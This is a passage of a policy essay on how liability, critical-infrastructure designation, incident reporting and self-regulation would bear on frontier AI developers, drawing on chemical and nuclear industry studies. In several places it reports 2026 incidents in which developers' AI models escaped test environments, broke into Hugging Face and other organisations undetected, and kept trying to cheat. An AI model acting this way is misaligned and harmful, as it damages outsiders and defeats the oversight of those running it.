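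These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also set the strength of competition so that racing companies would choose to spend half their computing power on this research. That choice partly builds in the finding that competition explains most of the excess danger. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, competition's estimated share of the excess falls from 65 to 44 per cent. The common rule isn't necessarily best for society, because Gan leaves out losses to people outside the industry and benefits to customers.

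Another finding is that if one company voluntarily slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, so the danger falls much less than under a common rule. Safety spending alone also reduces the danger less than slowing down does. Requiring every company to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, instead of 5 per cent, would reduce the chance of a catastrophe only to about 54 per cent.

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan concludes that the audits could make development safer but that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from developing AI quickly.

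Competition can also make companies more careful. Tsoy models a company that supplies AI to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Competition between the agencies generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may still spend too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit of its safety spending.

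Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the people who suffer in the travel example are customers, who can switch to a competitor. If a developer's model breaks into someone's server, that person may never have been the developer's customer and so can't respond by switching.

### Reputation, staff and missing knowledge

A common reply to the argument about external losses is that companies bear more of them than economists assume. In a paper opposing new cyber-security laws, the Mercatus Center (2012) argued that an external loss does not necessarily mean the market has failed, since companies often end up bearing such losses themselves. After a serious accident, a developer could lose customers and good engineers, and lawmakers might impose rules it dislikes, all of which would raise L.

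These pressures can greatly increase spending on safety. Each time L doubles, the company in the example spends another $14 million and halves the risk. If fear for its reputation raised L from $1 billion to $4 billion, it would spend about $60 million and accept a risk of 0.5 per cent. Real developers therefore probably take more care than they would if they considered only their repair bills.

But the company would not reduce the risk to 0.1 per cent until L reached $20 billion, so the damage to its business would have to be as large as the damage to everybody else. These pressures also depend on somebody finding out about the accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-in. If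 only half of a company's accidents become public, the threat to its reputation counts for about half as much when it sets its safety budget.

Another reply is that developers may lack knowledge rather than motivation. The managers in the example know exactly how dangerous their work is, but a company with a new technology may not. If the managers believed the starting risk was 2 per cent when it was really 10, they would see no reason to spend anything, and the risk would stay at 10 per cent. If the government or another company showed them the true figure, they would spend $32 million and cut the risk to 2 per cent. Other people's expected loss would fall from $1.9 billion to $380 million.

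This is a good economic reason to cooperate with developers even when they are sources of hazard. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to find the break-ins its own models had carried out, which gives the argument some support.

In the example, however, the benefit of knowledge stops at 2 per cent. Even when the managers understand the danger, they have no reason of their own to spend the other $60 million.

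### The case for liability

Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a report about frontier AI, that developers should pay for the harm their models cause. In the worked example, full liability would raise L to $20 billion, and a company that could pay that much would choose to spend $92 million on safety. Officials would not have to know the formula for p(x) or decide which precautions were worthwhile. The company would work that out itself, and it probably knows more about its models than officials do.

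Weil and Arnold add that liability adjusts to the size of the harm and requires less political agreement in advance. People who disagree about whether AI could cause a disaster can still agree that a company should pay if one happens. They think the case for liability is strongest for extreme risks and for harm to strangers, who, unlike customers, cannot negotiate a contract that settles who pays for an accident.

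Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price, which makes companies pay for the damage from their emissions. Decades of reasonably clear climate science did not by themselves give oil companies enough reason to emit less, so they doubt that publishing safety information or letting outsiders assess the risks would be enough for AI. A tax on dangerous AI would be impractical because nobody can measure the risk beforehand, but courts can measure much of the harm afterwards. Weil and Arnold also oppose laws that would protect developers from lawsuits in return for modest steps such as disclosure, because a protected developer would have much less reason to take any precaution that the law did not require.

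Liability depends on victims knowing whom to sue. Weil and Arnold expect that people will generally be able to trace harm to a particular AI system and its developer. This is not always easy. Hugging Face learned whose models had broken in only when OpenAI told it. Schäfer and Schönenberger describe a partial remedy: courts could increase damages to account for victims who never sue. If only half of victims sue, courts would double the damages. To set the increase accurately, they would need to know how many victims don't sue.

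Weil and Arnold consider liability especially suitable for extreme risks because regulators do not yet know which precautions to require. But these risks are also the most likely to cause damage that exceeds a developer's assets, which makes Shavell's problem most severe. Mandatory insurance could help by making more money available and by giving insurers a reason to demand precautions. Weil and Arnold stress that insurance would not work without liability, because an insurer has little reason to price or prevent losses that its customer never has to pay for.

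Insurance can also make a company less careful, since the insurer then pays for its accidents. Shavell found that this depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. It is easier for an insurer to check that a factory has sprinklers than to check how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. To judge how careful a frontier AI developer is, an insurer would probably need to see how the developer tests its newest models, including those it never intends to sell.

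## Tools made for victims, applied to AI developers

The fourth premise of the argument is that the tools of cooperative defence, which officials designed for victims of attack, can make a source of hazard even less careful. Officials, like insurers, would need to see how a developer tests its newest models before they could judge how careful it is. In cooperative defence they mostly see what the company chooses to show them. AI has no sector of its own, but the debate over giving it one shows which tools developers would get, and the accidents of 2026 suggest how those tools would have worked.

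### The proposal to designate AI

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called on the president to make AI a critical infrastructure sector. The proposed sector would include everything "whose primary purpose is the development, training, deployment, and operation of AI systems". That covers models and their weights, the data centres that run them, the companies that design and make the chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. It also covers power lines and fibre cables built specifically for AI. A frontier developer would therefore be in the same sector as chip factories and cloud companies.

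ARI applies CISA's four criteria for a new sector. It argues that AI companies perform a common function and that losing them would be debilitating, because government, finance and energy increasingly depend on a handful of models. It cites a 2024 survey in which 64 per cent of federal employees used AI at least several times a week. The survey is better evidence of how widely people use AI than of what would happen if it stopped working.

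On the remaining criteria (a gap in existing rules and a benefit from coordination), ARI compares AI with space systems and the bioeconomy, which President Biden left off the list in 2024. Officials thought that space was already part of many other sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. ARI argues that no existing regulator covers AI's risks and that no other industry faces threats such as poisoned training data or stolen model weights. It adds that a company's own protection "stops at the firm's perimeter". But the objection to a space sector largely applies to AI too, since ARI itself argues that AI has spread into almost every industry.

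Nearly all the threats in ARI's report are attacks on AI. One of the few exceptions is AI-written code, which had caused serious security weaknesses at a fifth of the organisations in one survey. ARI apparently did most of its research before the July break-in at Hugging Face, which may explain why no recommendation deals directly with a developer's model attacking somebody else.

As part of the proposal, ARI wants Congress to have CISA audit the physical, computer and staff security of AI data centres, and then work with companies on "enforceable security standards". ARI argued in its press release for the report that voluntary corporate measures should not be AI's only protection. In June, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) had already proposed federal security baselines for data centres, mainly to protect them from power failures, physical attacks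 and hackers.

Enforceable standards could also cover a developer's own mistakes, such as a badly isolated test environment, because ARI counts the systems that developers use to evaluate models as part of the sector. ARI also wants CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to classify AI systems partly by their potential effect on health and safety.

The president could designate the sector without Congress, but ARI's enforceable standards would first need an act of Congress. If only the president acted, developers would get intelligence, priority for federal help and perhaps faster building permits. Their main new duty would be to report cyber incidents, under a rule that CISA has not finished.

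### What officials want

ARI's report asks for a lead agency but doesn't name one. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote it, told CyberScoop that CISA made the most sense because it already oversees eight sectors and coordinates across government. Matt Hayden, the former DHS official, expects at least frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, in a new or existing sector. He also predicted that agencies would fight over jurisdiction, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have played larger roles in the Trump administration's AI policy.

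Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that OpenAI, Anthropic and data centre operators would eventually be designated critical infrastructure. He warned against simply telling a new AI sector to work like the other 16, which he said were "all over the place".

Congress has focused on the data centres themselves. At a House cybersecurity subcommittee hearing on 29 April 2026, the chairman, Andy Ogles, complained that no agency was clearly responsible for data centre security, according to ClearanceJobs. MeriTalk's *Data centers, satellites could gain critical infrastructure label* reported that Congress was considering designating both AI data centres and space systems as critical infrastructure, after a recommendation from Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

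In written testimony, Montgomery (2026) asked for less, recommending designation only for space systems and a CISA explanation of where data centres fit in the existing sectors. He said designating space was "not about regulating the industry". His testimony was mostly about hostile states, but his main American example of a data centre failure shows that data centre operators, too, can do a great deal of harm without an attacker. In October 2025 a configuration error at Amazon's cloud business disrupted banks, an airline and telephone companies, and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars in less than a day.

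Security executives who spoke to ClearanceJobs doubted that a label would achieve much. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that Washington tends to call things critical "without building the machinery needed to protect" them. Matt Wyckhouse, who runs the security company Finite State, wanted operators to prove their security with evidence instead of filling in voluntary checklists. His company might well sell such evidence, but that would not make his argument wrong.

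The administration has shown little interest in making AI a critical infrastructure sector. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, regards AI as "generated and derived from" infrastructure. He called data centres and communications "probably critical". CISA is also shifting its focus from whole sectors to the systems whose loss would do the most damage. Under that approach, the government could protect a data centre without treating the company that trains models there as critical.

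On 1 October, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, warned against overregulating AI and called for closer collaboration with industry (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). A month later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the administration's new group on AI did not include CISA, the agency that ARI would put in charge. Experts thought its absence could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators.

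### Secrecy about accidents

A designated developer would get much the same tools as a power company or a bank, but each tool has a different effect when the danger comes from the company itself.

| Tool | Company as target | Company as source of hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports | The victim speaks up and attackers learn nothing | People at risk may never hear of an accident |
| Liability shield | The victim can warn others at less legal risk | The company may pay less for harm it causes |
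| Closed advisory council | Companies can discuss weak points frankly | The company can shape its own rules while outsiders are absent |
| Free services | Poor operators get security they could not afford | A rich company can cut its own spending |
| Incident reporting | Officials can warn the next victim | The duty falls on the victim |
| Voluntary guidance | A willing company learns how to protect itself | An unwilling company can ignore it |

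When a bank tells CISA how thieves got into its network, keeping the report secret also protects the bank's customers, because publishing the weakness would help other thieves. CISA has already extended this kind of sharing to AI through its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which describes how developers, providers and users of AI can voluntarily share information about incidents.

After a developer's accident, the people who most need the information are often outside the company and may not have noticed anything. Suppose a developer reported a break-in by its own model only to DHS, as protected information under the 2002 act. The department could still issue a warning, but it would have to protect the reporting company's identity, so the victim might learn about the break-in without learning whose model did it.

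American law treats pollution differently. Since 1986, factories above a certain size that handle listed toxic chemicals have had to report each year how much they release into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each factory, so neighbours can look up what it emits. Until the chemical security programme lapsed in 2023, the same plant could be required both to report its emissions for publication and to give the government a confidential plan for keeping terrorists out.

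A developer could similarly publish its accidents while keeping the details of unrepaired flaws secret. But counting accidents would be harder than measuring emissions, because a developer finds many of them only by searching its records. Developers that didn't search would therefore look safer in a public register of AI accidents, unless they were also required to search.

### Protection from lawsuits

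The liability shield in the 2015 information-sharing act is narrow, so it hardly weakens a developer's reasons to be careful. If OpenAI sent other companies the technical traces of its agents' attack, the act might well protect it from a lawsuit over sending them, but would not protect it from a lawsuit by Hugging Face over the break-in.

The 2002 act is a greater worry, because plaintiffs cannot directly use what a company has submitted. They can still get the same facts in other ways, such as by demanding the developer's own records in court. But they have to know whom to sue, which the act's confidentiality makes harder to find out.

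A broader shield could do damage. The company in the earlier example would lose $1 billion in an accident that cost other people $19 billion. If $200 million of the company's loss is compensation to victims, and a new law removes that liability, the company stands to lose $800 million instead. By the formula p* = 20/L, with L in millions, it then accepts a risk of 2.5 per cent rather than 2, and its safety spending falls from about $32 million to $28 million. Victims would bear $19.2 billion of the loss from an accident, so their expected loss rises from $380 million to $480 million.

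The shield might still be worth having if it led companies to share useful information. In the example, the risk would return to 2 per cent if what they learned from one another made each dollar of safety spending a quarter more effective. Nobody has measured either effect for AI, so the example only illustrates what a government would have to weigh. It does suggest that a shield covering the accident itself needs a much stronger justification than one covering a warning about thieves.

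### Closed councils and free help

Council meetings under ANCHOR-CI, the framework that replaced the old advisory system in July, are closed to the public, although CISA must post their agendas, according to AFCEA. The exemption from the open-meetings law also lets officials choose members for their expertise without balancing public interests, according to an opinion piece in CyberScoop. The exemption is sensible when members are discussing how someone might open a dam's gates.

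Privacy is less sensible when a council is discussing how a developer should test its models. ARI wants the lead agency to create security standards with the private sector, and a council would be a natural place to do it. Developers could then help write their own rules in private, without representatives from the companies that host other people's data or the hospitals that use AI agents. The new framework allows CISA's director to appoint such representatives but doesn't require it. Councils only give advice, so the harm from a one-sided council would depend on how readily officials followed that advice.

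A different problem with free services is that a company may spend less on security itself when it gets help with its starting risk, as the economic example showed. This is a bigger concern for a frontier developer, which has plenty of spending to cut, than for a small water utility with no security staff.

The help is also scarce. CISA has lost about a third of its workforce and scaled back its assistance to infrastructure operators, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). Montgomery told Congress that the agency had found 40 per cent of posts in key areas vacant, and that its division dealing with industry had reportedly lost as much as 95 per cent of its staff. ARI proposes that the government identify the most important AI companies and give them priority. Advisers sent to OpenAI would have less time for rural waterworks,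 which need their help more and cannot afford to buy it elsewhere.

The argument is weaker for help that a developer cannot buy, such as classified intelligence about foreign spies. It is also weaker for a review of how a developer isolates its models, if the developer acts on the findings.

One item on ARI's list could directly increase the danger. It would let the lead agency coordinate financing, faster permits and use of the Defense Production Act, under which the president can put some industrial orders ahead of others. Faster construction gives a power company spare capacity for emergencies, but it gives an AI developer more computing power to train and test dangerous models. Even if the developer took as much care with each test as before, it would run more of them.

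The Mercatus Center opposes using the infrastructure framework to regulate AI, and adds that the framework already fails even at its non-regulatory goals. Someone who wants binding duties on developers could agree that it fails and ask for a separate law.

### Who has to report a break-in

The incident-reporting act of 2022 applies to serious cyber incidents that a company "experiences". ARI expects designation to bring AI companies under the act. If spies then stole OpenAI's model weights after the final rule took effect, OpenAI would have to report the theft within 72 hours. If an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, then Hugging Face, not OpenAI, would have to report the break-in, provided the rule covered companies of its kind.

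OpenAI's lawyers might have to consider whether a model's escape from its test environment was also an incident at OpenAI. That reading is possible, but it would make the duty depend on damage to the developer's own systems. The British government's test, which deliberately allowed internet access, suggests that a model with such access could break into a hospital without escaping from anything.

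A duty on victims to report an incident also fails when they don't know about it. The 72 hours start when a company reasonably believes that an incident has happened, so they would never have started for the two organisations that had not noticed Anthropic's models. The Australian agency responsible for the Medicare portal learned of the intrusion from OpenAI weeks after OpenAI's staff had documented it, and a duty on the agency to report would have achieved nothing in those weeks.

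Even an alert victim knows only part of what happened. Hugging Face could not identify the intruder or know about the other online services involved. Only OpenAI could list everyone affected, so a government that wanted to warn them would need to hear from OpenAI.

The 2022 act therefore leaves open what the company running an intruding agent owes to the victim or the government. The question gets harder when customers run agents themselves. If a travel agency's AI agent breaks into an airline's computers, the travel agency knows what task it set, but the developer may hold the records of what the agent did. A rule that covered only one of them could miss evidence held by the other.

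### Advice on testing agents

On 16 October 2026, CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI standards centre published voluntary joint guidance for companies that test AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed security guidance on test environments. The agencies wrote that the summer's incidents had raised "novel considerations for incident prevention, response, and reporting".

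The guidance addresses a source of hazard, since it is meant to stop developers' own models from getting out. So the agencies that practise cooperative defence can recognise this danger and advise on it, but they cannot make anyone follow the advice.

One recommendation is that developers be more open to working with "independent, external auditors", who would assess how they contain and monitor agents under test. Critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a few little-known research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they do not use established security firms. OpenAI used both kinds of reviewer after the Hugging Face break-in. Their work requires different skills, because a firm that is good at tracing intruders through a network may know little about why a model keeps trying to cheat.

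Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than what kind of auditor it is. A developer that hires its own auditor can limit what the auditor sees, and under voluntary guidance it can choose not to hire one. The agencies also advise that, after hearing about the risks, executives should decide whether to pause or restart a project. An executive with more authority than the person on call might have stopped OpenAI's test on 27 June, or might have been more worried about the delay and let the test continue.

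Voluntary guidance does not obviously make a developer less careful, which counts against the fourth premise. It could even make a developer more careful, because a court in a negligence case has to decide what proper care would have been, and the victim's lawyer could point to federal advice that the developer had ignored. The main risk is that ministers or members of Congress will treat the guidance as a solution and put off writing rules.

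### The case for protected sharing

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks from frontier AI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that such sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will lead to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

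The Forum distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies the authorities after a serious event, often because the law requires it. It does not oppose mandatory reporting, but it wants precise definitions, enough time for analysis, and voluntary channels for near misses and early warning signs. It also wants to ensure that taking part in a sharing group does not itself trigger a duty to report, because companies would then withhold information.

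Experience with ordinary infrastructure supports the Forum's view. After DHS abolished the advisory council framework in 2025, the oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until the legal protections returned, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026). Those companies were mostly discussing what attackers might do to them. A developer reporting its own accident has more to lose, so it is even more likely to stay silent.

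But that is also a reason to make reporting compulsory. The more a disclosure would embarrass a company, the more protection the government must offer before the company volunteers it. To get a voluntary report of a serious accident, the government may have to grant immunity for the conduct it wants to discourage.

The events of July also suggest that private sharing is not enough. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been part of the Forum's agreement for more than a year, yet Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement, nearly two months after one of OpenAI's teams had seen a warning sign. The Frontier Model Forum reports that sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements in its first year, but does not describe them. The agreement may well have helped against hackers and misuse, but in this case publicity worked better.

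Legislators could limit a shield to information about attackers. The Forum's agreement covers three kinds of information, and the limit would be easy to apply to two of them. Details of who is trying to steal a model would qualify. A developer's discovery that its model can help make biological weapons, or act dangerously on its own, would not, because it concerns the developer's own product. Flaws in a model's safeguards are harder to classify. A trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards is a method of attack, but also evidence that the safeguards were weak. A shield could protect the developer when it warns others about the trick, but leave it liable for harm the weakness had already caused.

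Aviation, which the Forum mentions as a source of lessons, has a similar compromise. American pilots can report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator will then generally waive penalties for unintended violations, but not for accidents or crimes. An AI version could protect reports of near misses while requiring developers to report every break-in. That requirement would apply whether or not a developer belonged to the sharing group, so it would lose nothing by joining. The Forum could accept this without giving up its main point.

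### Surveillance of critics

In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, published in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, Boguslaw (2026) claims that designation would make it easier for AI companies and federal law enforcement to exchange information about American citizens. He writes that it would "serve largely" to increase surveillance of people who criticise AI.

Boguslaw attributes the claim that surveillance is the main aim of designation to unnamed sources. He also discusses ARI's report, but its recommendations give the claim little support. ARI wants intelligence agencies to assess risks to the AI sector and share their findings with companies where the law allows, and none of its recommendations concerns protesters or critics. The evidence therefore does not establish the claim.

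The weaker claim, that designation could have this effect, is plausible. Cooperative defence covers physical attacks as well as hacking, and many Americans oppose building data centres. Police officers who warn a company about planned sabotage might also pass on the names of people planning a lawful march. The same could happen at a pipeline or a power station. A presidential memorandum designating the sector could forbid agencies from giving companies information about lawful protest.

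## What self-regulation did in polluting industries

The argument's fifth premise is that self-regulation has a poor record with hazards. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in the American chemical industry, where a public register of toxic emissions lets them compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with companies that did not.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the reputation of every chemical company, because most people did not distinguish between them. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety rules that every member had to adopt.

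Members accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes set out practices to follow but no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing cuts in waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

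The first large test came in 2000 from King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent. They then estimated what a typical plant of the same size, in the same line of business and the same year, would emit, and scored each plant on the difference:

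relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

The companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than their competitors on this measure. By one statistical method, they also improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. A second method controlled for lasting differences between companies and found no significant effect. That method can detect an effect only through the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed one. Neither method found any sign that membership helped.

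Over the same ten years, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member could therefore have truthfully reported progress, and only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme was probably not the reason. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that public pressure and greater efficiency had caused most of the reduction (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)).

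Companies chose whether to join the programme, which makes members hard to compare with non-members. If companies with old, dirty plants joined to learn from the others, their slow progress might reflect their plants rather than the programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to solve this problem with data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that would make a company more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, and membership would then also apply to its plant in Louisiana, although that plant had faced no local pressure.

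By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of normal progress. The exact figure should be treated with some caution because the earlier draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in only some versions of the calculation. It found no average reduction either, so neither version showed that the programme made members cleaner.

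King and Lenox suggest that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because membership worked as a "smoke screen". Outsiders could no longer easily tell careful companies from careless ones, so the careless ones faced less pressure and could make less effort. This is also some of the best available evidence for the fourth premise, that help designed for responsible companies can weaken the incentives of a source of hazard to be careful.

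### Fewer accidents

The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, found a much smaller fall of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that would have saved $180 million a year.

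This is the strongest evidence against the fifth premise, and it matters for AI because a model escaping from a test is more like an explosion than like routine emissions. The two results probably differ because of who bears the loss. An explosion kills a company's own workers, wrecks its equipment and stops production, while most of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. A programme that spreads good safety practice therefore gives managers something they already want, but it has much less to offer a manager who would have to spend money to benefit strangers.

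If this explanation is right, self-regulation should work fairly well for AI accidents that harm the developer and badly for those that harm other people. The break-in at Hugging Face was sudden, like an explosion, but much of the harm fell on somebody other than OpenAI, as it does with emissions.

The improvement in chemical safety may also have been temporary. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) applied a similar method to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. The programme may have helped mainly in its early years, when Bhopal was still recent, or other companies may have caught up by copying its members.

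### Outside certification

Critics had long complained that nobody checked whether members kept their commitments. In 1992 the campaign group Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and about 19 plants answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other member companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

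In June 2002, the association approved independent certification. It became compulsory in 2005, and companies had to renew it every three years. Yosie, the vice-president responsible for the programme, replied to Lenox's criticism by citing the new management system and outside verification of a new security programme. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had helped Responsible Care to "achieve its promise".

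The evidence since then is disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, before and after certification became compulsory, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li and colleagues made the same comparison for accidents at 1,460 plants and found no significant effect, including on fatal accidents.

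One reason may be that the certifiers examined a company's management system and not its results. A company could have a good written procedure for reducing waste and still produce a lot of it. Another explanation for the accident result, according to Li and colleagues, is that companies already had good reason to prevent accidents, so an auditor had little to add. Government rules had also caught up with the programme's requirements by 2002.

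These studies give reason for caution about the audits that AI developers promised in the White House accord of September 2026. OpenAI had a working monitoring tool and a person on call when it let its test continue on 27 June. An auditor who checked only that such procedures existed might well have approved them, and would have had a better chance of finding the problem by also looking at what staff did after real alerts.

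### The dispute over 33/50

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a different kind of voluntary programme, called 33/50. It asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. Companies could choose their own targets, and there was no penalty for refusing to join or for leaving. The programme was closer to cooperative defence than to pure self-regulation, because the government set the national goals, asked companies for help and offered publicity and technical information in return.

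Releases had fallen by 55 per cent by 1995, from 1.5 billion pounds to 672 million, and had reached the 50 per cent goal a year early. EPA (1999) attributed this mainly to the companies that took part. About 1,300 joined, only 13 per cent of those eligible, but they accounted for more than 60 per cent of the original releases. The agency's figures also allow a comparison between participants and non-participants, before and during the programme.

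| Group | Change 1988–1990, before the programme | Change 1990–1995, during it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that joined | −20.5% | −54.6% |
| Companies that did not join | −7.1% | −35.8% |
| All companies, the 17 chemicals | −15.4% | −46.9% |
| All companies, other reported chemicals | −14.3% | −25.3% |

The companies that joined reduced their releases much more during the programme than those that didn't, but they had also been reducing them almost three times as fast before they were invited. Some probably joined because they were already cleaning up and could get the publicity at little extra cost. More than a quarter of the total fall in releases by 1995 happened before the programme began.

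About another fifth came from the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, which damages the ozone layer. An international treaty required countries to phase it out, and the United States banned its production from January 1996, so companies would have had to stop using it anyway. But releases of the remaining chemicals also fell by half, and once the programme started, releases of the 17 chemicals as a group fell much faster than those of other toxic chemicals.

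Economists disagree about how much credit the programme deserves. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied 2,034 plants owned by 197 participating companies, comparing plants that had made their own commitments with plants that had not. Releases fell over time, but a plant's own commitment was not associated with the fall. This comparison might miss part of the programme's effect, because a chief executive whose company joined could have ordered reductions at every plant, including those without their own commitments.

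Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found instead that participants reduced releases significantly faster. They also used plant-level data, but included plants whose parent companies had never joined. They argue that earlier studies obscured the effect by treating every plant of a participating company as a participant.

The programme may have caused some of the fall, but probably far less than the headline figure of 55 per cent. Even a small reduction could have been worthwhile if the alternative was no action at all. Resources' *How well do voluntary environmental programs really work* points out that governments mostly use voluntary programmes for pollutants they do not yet regulate and may struggle to pass laws against.

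Both chemical programmes also had the advantage of a public emissions register, which AI lacks. Without the register, Responsible Care's members could have kept advertising the industry's progress as their own, and nobody could have proved them wrong.

### Why reactor operators did better

The best case for self-regulation of a dangerous industry is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators set up in 1979 after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and concluded that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

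INPO's inspectors include experienced staff on loan from other nuclear operators, who can recognize a badly run control room. They visit each plant regularly and grade it. INPO shares the grades with the chief executives of all the operators, so the head of a poorly run company has to face peers who know how it was graded. Chemical companies also tried to embarrass laggards in private meetings, but they relied on each company's assessment of itself.

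The operators care about each other's grades because an accident at one plant could turn the public against every reactor in the country, as the title of Rees's book suggests. Federal law also requires all reactor operators to contribute if damage from an accident exceeds the insurance of the plant where it happened. The operators jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection can cost a company money before any accident happens.

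INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the commission its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission ordered the plant to shut down. Operators know this could happen to them if they ignore INPO's inspectors. INPO's record therefore shows that self-regulation can work under a strong regulator, but it provides little evidence about whether it could work without one.

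The evidence for INPO's success is also weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every operator joined, so there were no similar companies outside the institute to compare with its members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in industries with few companies. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and the effect of those rules is hard to separate statistically from INPO's.

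Frontier AI developers share some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are a handful of them, they have the expertise to inspect each other, and a disaster at one could lead to hostile laws for all. But nuclear operators hardly competed with each other, because most sold electricity at regulated prices to customers in their own region. An engineer from one operator could inspect another's plant without learning anything that would win customers. A Google engineer who inspected OpenAI's newest model would learn a great deal, so OpenAI would have good reason to keep that engineer out. Developers also have no insurer that plays a similar role, and no regulator with the power to stop a test.

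### What the threat of a law is worth

Regulators can influence companies even before a law exists. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, produced the standard model of how this works. A company and a regulator negotiate, and both know that if they fail to agree, the legislature may pass a law. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture slides based on a textbook by the economist Charles Kolstad, gives the condition under which the company accepts a deal:

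cost of the voluntary measures ≤ p × cost of the law

Here p is the chance that the law will pass if there is no deal. If the law would cost the company $100 million and has a 20 per cent chance of passing, the company expects to lose $20 million by refusing a deal, so it will accept voluntary measures costing at most $20 million. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, it will accept up to $50 million, and if the chance falls to 5 per cent, only $5 million.

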